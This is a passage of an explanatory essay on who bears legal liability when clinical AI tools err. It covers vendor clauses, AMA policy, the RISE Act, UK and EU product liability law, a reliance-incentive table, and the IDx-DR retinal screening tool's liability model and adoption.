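A developer can easily write a clause of this kind, which makes the doctor responsible for catching the tool's mistakes but does not give her the time or information to do so. If courts generally accept such clauses, every company has a reason to sell its tool as mere advice, however difficult the advice is to check. The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, though, and other judges may look at how doctors use a tool in practice. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around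 the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

Contracts can also shift costs after a patient has won. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might end up paying for a vendor's mistake. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 article, says in Medical Brief that a patient's lawsuit can be complicated because the companies and hospitals involved may blame one another, and may already have divided the costs in an agreement the patient has never seen. The patient may also struggle to get information about how the tool works, to propose a safer design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a report on medical AI with Cohen and others, thinks however that courts are well equipped to resolve such questions.

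### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

The doctor in these arrangements resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

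"Liability sink" is a narrower term for the person who ends up legally answerable for errors that arose elsewhere, as a heat sink draws heat from a computer chip. A doctor can face personal consequences for an error even when someone else pays for it. In England, the health service normally pays when a patient wins a claim against a hospital doctor it employs. The doctor may lose no money but still face a complaint, an investigation and years of worry. American doctors usually have insurance, but an official database records payments made on their behalf, and hospitals consult it when they hire. Reforms that change only who pays may therefore reduce the personal penalty for doctors less than their supporters expect.

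Neither term shows that a doctor is blameless. The chest radiologists at Urbanside had the time and the images to check their tool's marks, so it would be reasonable to hold them responsible for accepting a false mark. Both terms fit better when a doctor has seconds to approve an output she cannot examine.

### American proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to spread responsibility more widely. On 13 October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) reports that, under the framework, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. At the end of the month the AMA applied this approach to clinical AI in general. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026)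 reports that the AMA gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities because doctors don't control many aspects of a tool's development and use. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the proposal also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

On 9 November, AMA delegates adopted a policy that goes beyond the legal protection for doctors described earlier. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals and insurers that make doctors use a particular product to be responsible for the resulting errors.

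All of this guidance is voluntary. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) contrasts it with state laws, including a new California law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. That law protects a doctor's freedom to override the AI but does not settle who pays if she is wrong.

The AMA represents doctors, who would gain from its proposals, while hospitals and vendors would have to bear the costs. Hospitals generally want developers to take responsibility for monitoring AI, according to Bettelheim, while the device makers' trade group opposes extra monitoring that isn't based on a product's risk. If the law shields the doctor, a patient who cannot prove that the product was defective may have nobody left to sue. Compulsory insurance ensures that a vendor can pay, but it does not help the patient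 prove the case.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers of AI that doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" use to serve their clients. Developers would be immune from civil lawsuits over a tool's errors if they published documentation of how they trained and tested the model and how it should behave, told professionals about its known failures, and kept this information up to date. They would not be immune for recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and professionals would remain liable for their own negligence.

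Supporters can argue that this bargain would address opacity by giving companies a strong reason to reveal a tool's weaknesses, but doctors cannot learn from general documentation whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient. The bill also conflicts directly with the AMA's position, because it would leave the professional as the most obvious person to sue.

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed the bill, and any bill still pending lapses when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Other recent drafts would make developers easier to sue. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes one that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March 2026. It would allow claims against developers without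 proof of carelessness and bar courts from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released another draft with a similar aim in October. Developer immunity therefore seems unlikely to pass soon.

### Britain and the European Union

Medical Protection, a British non-profit that defends doctors against claims, called for law reform in June 2026. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises its paper, which warns that clinicians could face a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and become the "liability sink" if they follow bad advice. The paper also identifies a gap in Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, so a patient harmed by a diagnostic program has to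 prove that someone was negligent.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted on AI harms earlier in 2026 and planned a final statement for July. It is a group of judges and lawyers whose statements on new technology carry weight but do not bind courts. In its consultation paper, the taskforce said that the 1987 Act covers AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not AI sold on its own. It also argued that negligence law is flexible enough to examine everyone's conduct. A court might, for example, hold a hospital liable for buying a tool without testing it and the maker liable for exaggerating its accuracy. Phillips agrees that this flexibility is valuable but points out that nobody can predict the results, because there is hardly any case law on medical AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review product liability.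 In the meantime, professional bodies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on when a doctor should accept an AI's output, since courts consider such guidance when they set the standard of care.

The European Union has adopted a new Product Liability Directive that counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The maker cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the patient, or reduce that liability because a doctor also made a mistake. A licence like the one in Alabama would therefore give a European developer much less protection.

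The Directive will take time to have much effect because hospitals will keep using tools they bought under the old rules. A substantial update to one of those tools, however, may count as a new product and so fall under the Directive.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove. Courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics considered the law unnecessary alongside the new product rules, while supporters feared that patients would still struggle to prove negligence. The withdrawal may matter little to doctors who make the final decision because, as Berz notes, the proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on AI advice as raising no special difficulty,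 and these are the cases that most worry doctors.

### How the reforms would move reliance

Reforms that make developers pay more apply only when the tool was wrong. If a doctor overrides correct advice, the developer owes nothing because the product worked, and she bears the penalty herself. Such reforms can therefore lower her penalty for following wrong advice (F) but not her penalty for overriding correct advice (O), which pushes her towards following the AI.

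The table uses made-up penalties and starts from the self-protective professional in the earlier example, who loses 4 if she follows a wrong AI and 1 if she overrides a right one. The harm is again 1.

| Rule | Where it stands | F | O | She follows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 4 | 1 | 71% |
| RISE Act | American bill, not passed | 5 | 1 | 75% |
| Product liability for software | EU law for new products, proposal in Britain | 2 | 1 | 60% |
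| Shield only for doctors who follow AI | Part of the AMA's policy | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Shield for following and for declining | The AMA's full policy | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Duty to follow endorsed, interpretable AI | Berz's analysis | 1 | 4 | 29% |

If the AI is right in 69% of disagreements, the professional overrides it every time under the first two rules and follows it every time under the others. The RISE Act raises F slightly, assuming that patients who cannot sue the developer will pursue the professional harder. The required disclosures could offset this effect if they helped her recognise when the AI is likely to be right, as image quality did in the earlier example.

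The AMA's two protections push doctors in opposite directions. A law that shielded only doctors who follow AI would encourage them to accept advice that is probably wrong, because they would need only a 33% chance that it is right. Shielding doctors who decline the advice as well would return that threshold to 50%, where only the patient's interests affect the decision. If lawmakers passed only one of the protections, the result could be worse than either the policy's supporters or its critics intend.

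A shield can also weaken a doctor's reason to check the AI. Suppose she could find out, with some extra work, whether it is right. Under the starting penalties, she would override the AI if she didn't check. Her expected loss would be 0.69 × 2, or 1.38 per disagreement, so checking is worth up to 1.38 to her. With a full shield, she would follow the AI if she didn't check. Her expected loss would be 0.31, so checking is worth only up to 0.31. Her unchecked decisions are better than before, but she has less than a quarter of the incentive to catch the AI's mistakes. Her remaining incentive depends on how much she cares about the patient and how much time her hospital allows.

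Lawmakers could keep more of that incentive by protecting only doctors who examined the case first and recorded their own opinion. The AMA's condition that doctors use a tool "as intended" might have this effect if the tool's instructions described a realistic check. But the vendor writes the instructions, and a vendor that told doctors to verify every output independently could leave them with no protection in practice, much as the Alabama developer's licence left the decisions to doctors.

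A maker that had to pay for missed cancers, but seldom for unnecessary biopsies, would have a reason to set its tool to flag more possible cancers. Doctors would then see more false alarms and might dismiss the tool's marks, as Urbanside's breast radiologists did.

### Retinal screening by an AI whose maker accepts liability

The American company that makes IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, has already taken on liability for the tool's errors. The tool screens for damage to the blood vessels of the retina, which diabetes can cause and which can lead to blindness. Most people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. With IDx-DR, a clinic can do the screening without an eye specialist. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see a specialist or come back in a year, without a doctor reading the photographs first.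 American regulators authorised it in April 2018, the first time they had allowed an AI to make this kind of diagnosis autonomously.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in a trial conducted for the company that Abràmoff founded. Judged against expert graders who had more detailed images, it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

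At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 people screened have the disease, the tool finds 174 cases, misses 26 and sends 74 healthy people to a specialist. A company that accepts liability must plan for a steady number of missed cases, although a later screening may catch many of them before patients lose any sight.

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, 2020) argues that the creator of an autonomous AI should accept liability for harm from its diagnoses when a clinic uses it properly and for its approved purpose. Abràmoff's company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance to cover this liability. It does not accept liability for harm caused by a clinic screening the wrong patients or failing to tell patients their results. The AMA already had a matching policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News, that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept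 this liability" because they are best placed to manage it.

A maker's promise to take responsibility for a tool's errors will hardly reduce checking by a family doctor who does not examine retinas, because she has no opinion of her own to compare with the result. The same promise to a radiologist could do more harm, because she might otherwise have caught some of the tool's mistakes.

Despite these terms, the tool did not spread quickly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a large database of US insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for autonomous retinal screening. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, so this was a tiny share of the examinations they needed. Some clinics may have used the tool without billing for it, and the figure also includes competing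 products. The figure measures adoption rather than reliance, since a clinic that has bought the tool normally acts on its results.

An AI analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries had 67,306 claims in the same data, over four times as many as the eye examination, although a doctor interprets its results and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Payment is one likely reason. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has paid about $1,000 for the heart analysis and about $45 for the eye examination. The heart tool had billing codes from 2018, while autonomous retinal screening had no dedicated code until 2021 and no national Medicare price until 2022. The screening company accepted liability throughout. The two products differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of payment, but the comparison shows that clear liability was neither enough to bring wide use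 nor necessary for a faster start.

How a clinic fits the test into a visit also matters. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to have the AI examination during a clinic visit or to receive a referral to an eye specialist and some education. Within six months, all of the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The first group only had to stay at the clinic for a few more minutes. Liability cannot explain the difference, because the patients were not deciding who would be liable for an error.

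A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to take good photographs and fit the screening into a busy visit. If it screens few patients, it will be slow to recover those costs from payments of about $45 each. The company's promise to accept liability may still have persuaded some clinics that would otherwise have stayed away. To find out, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar screening tools sold with and without such a promise, but the billing code does not identify which company's tool a clinic used.
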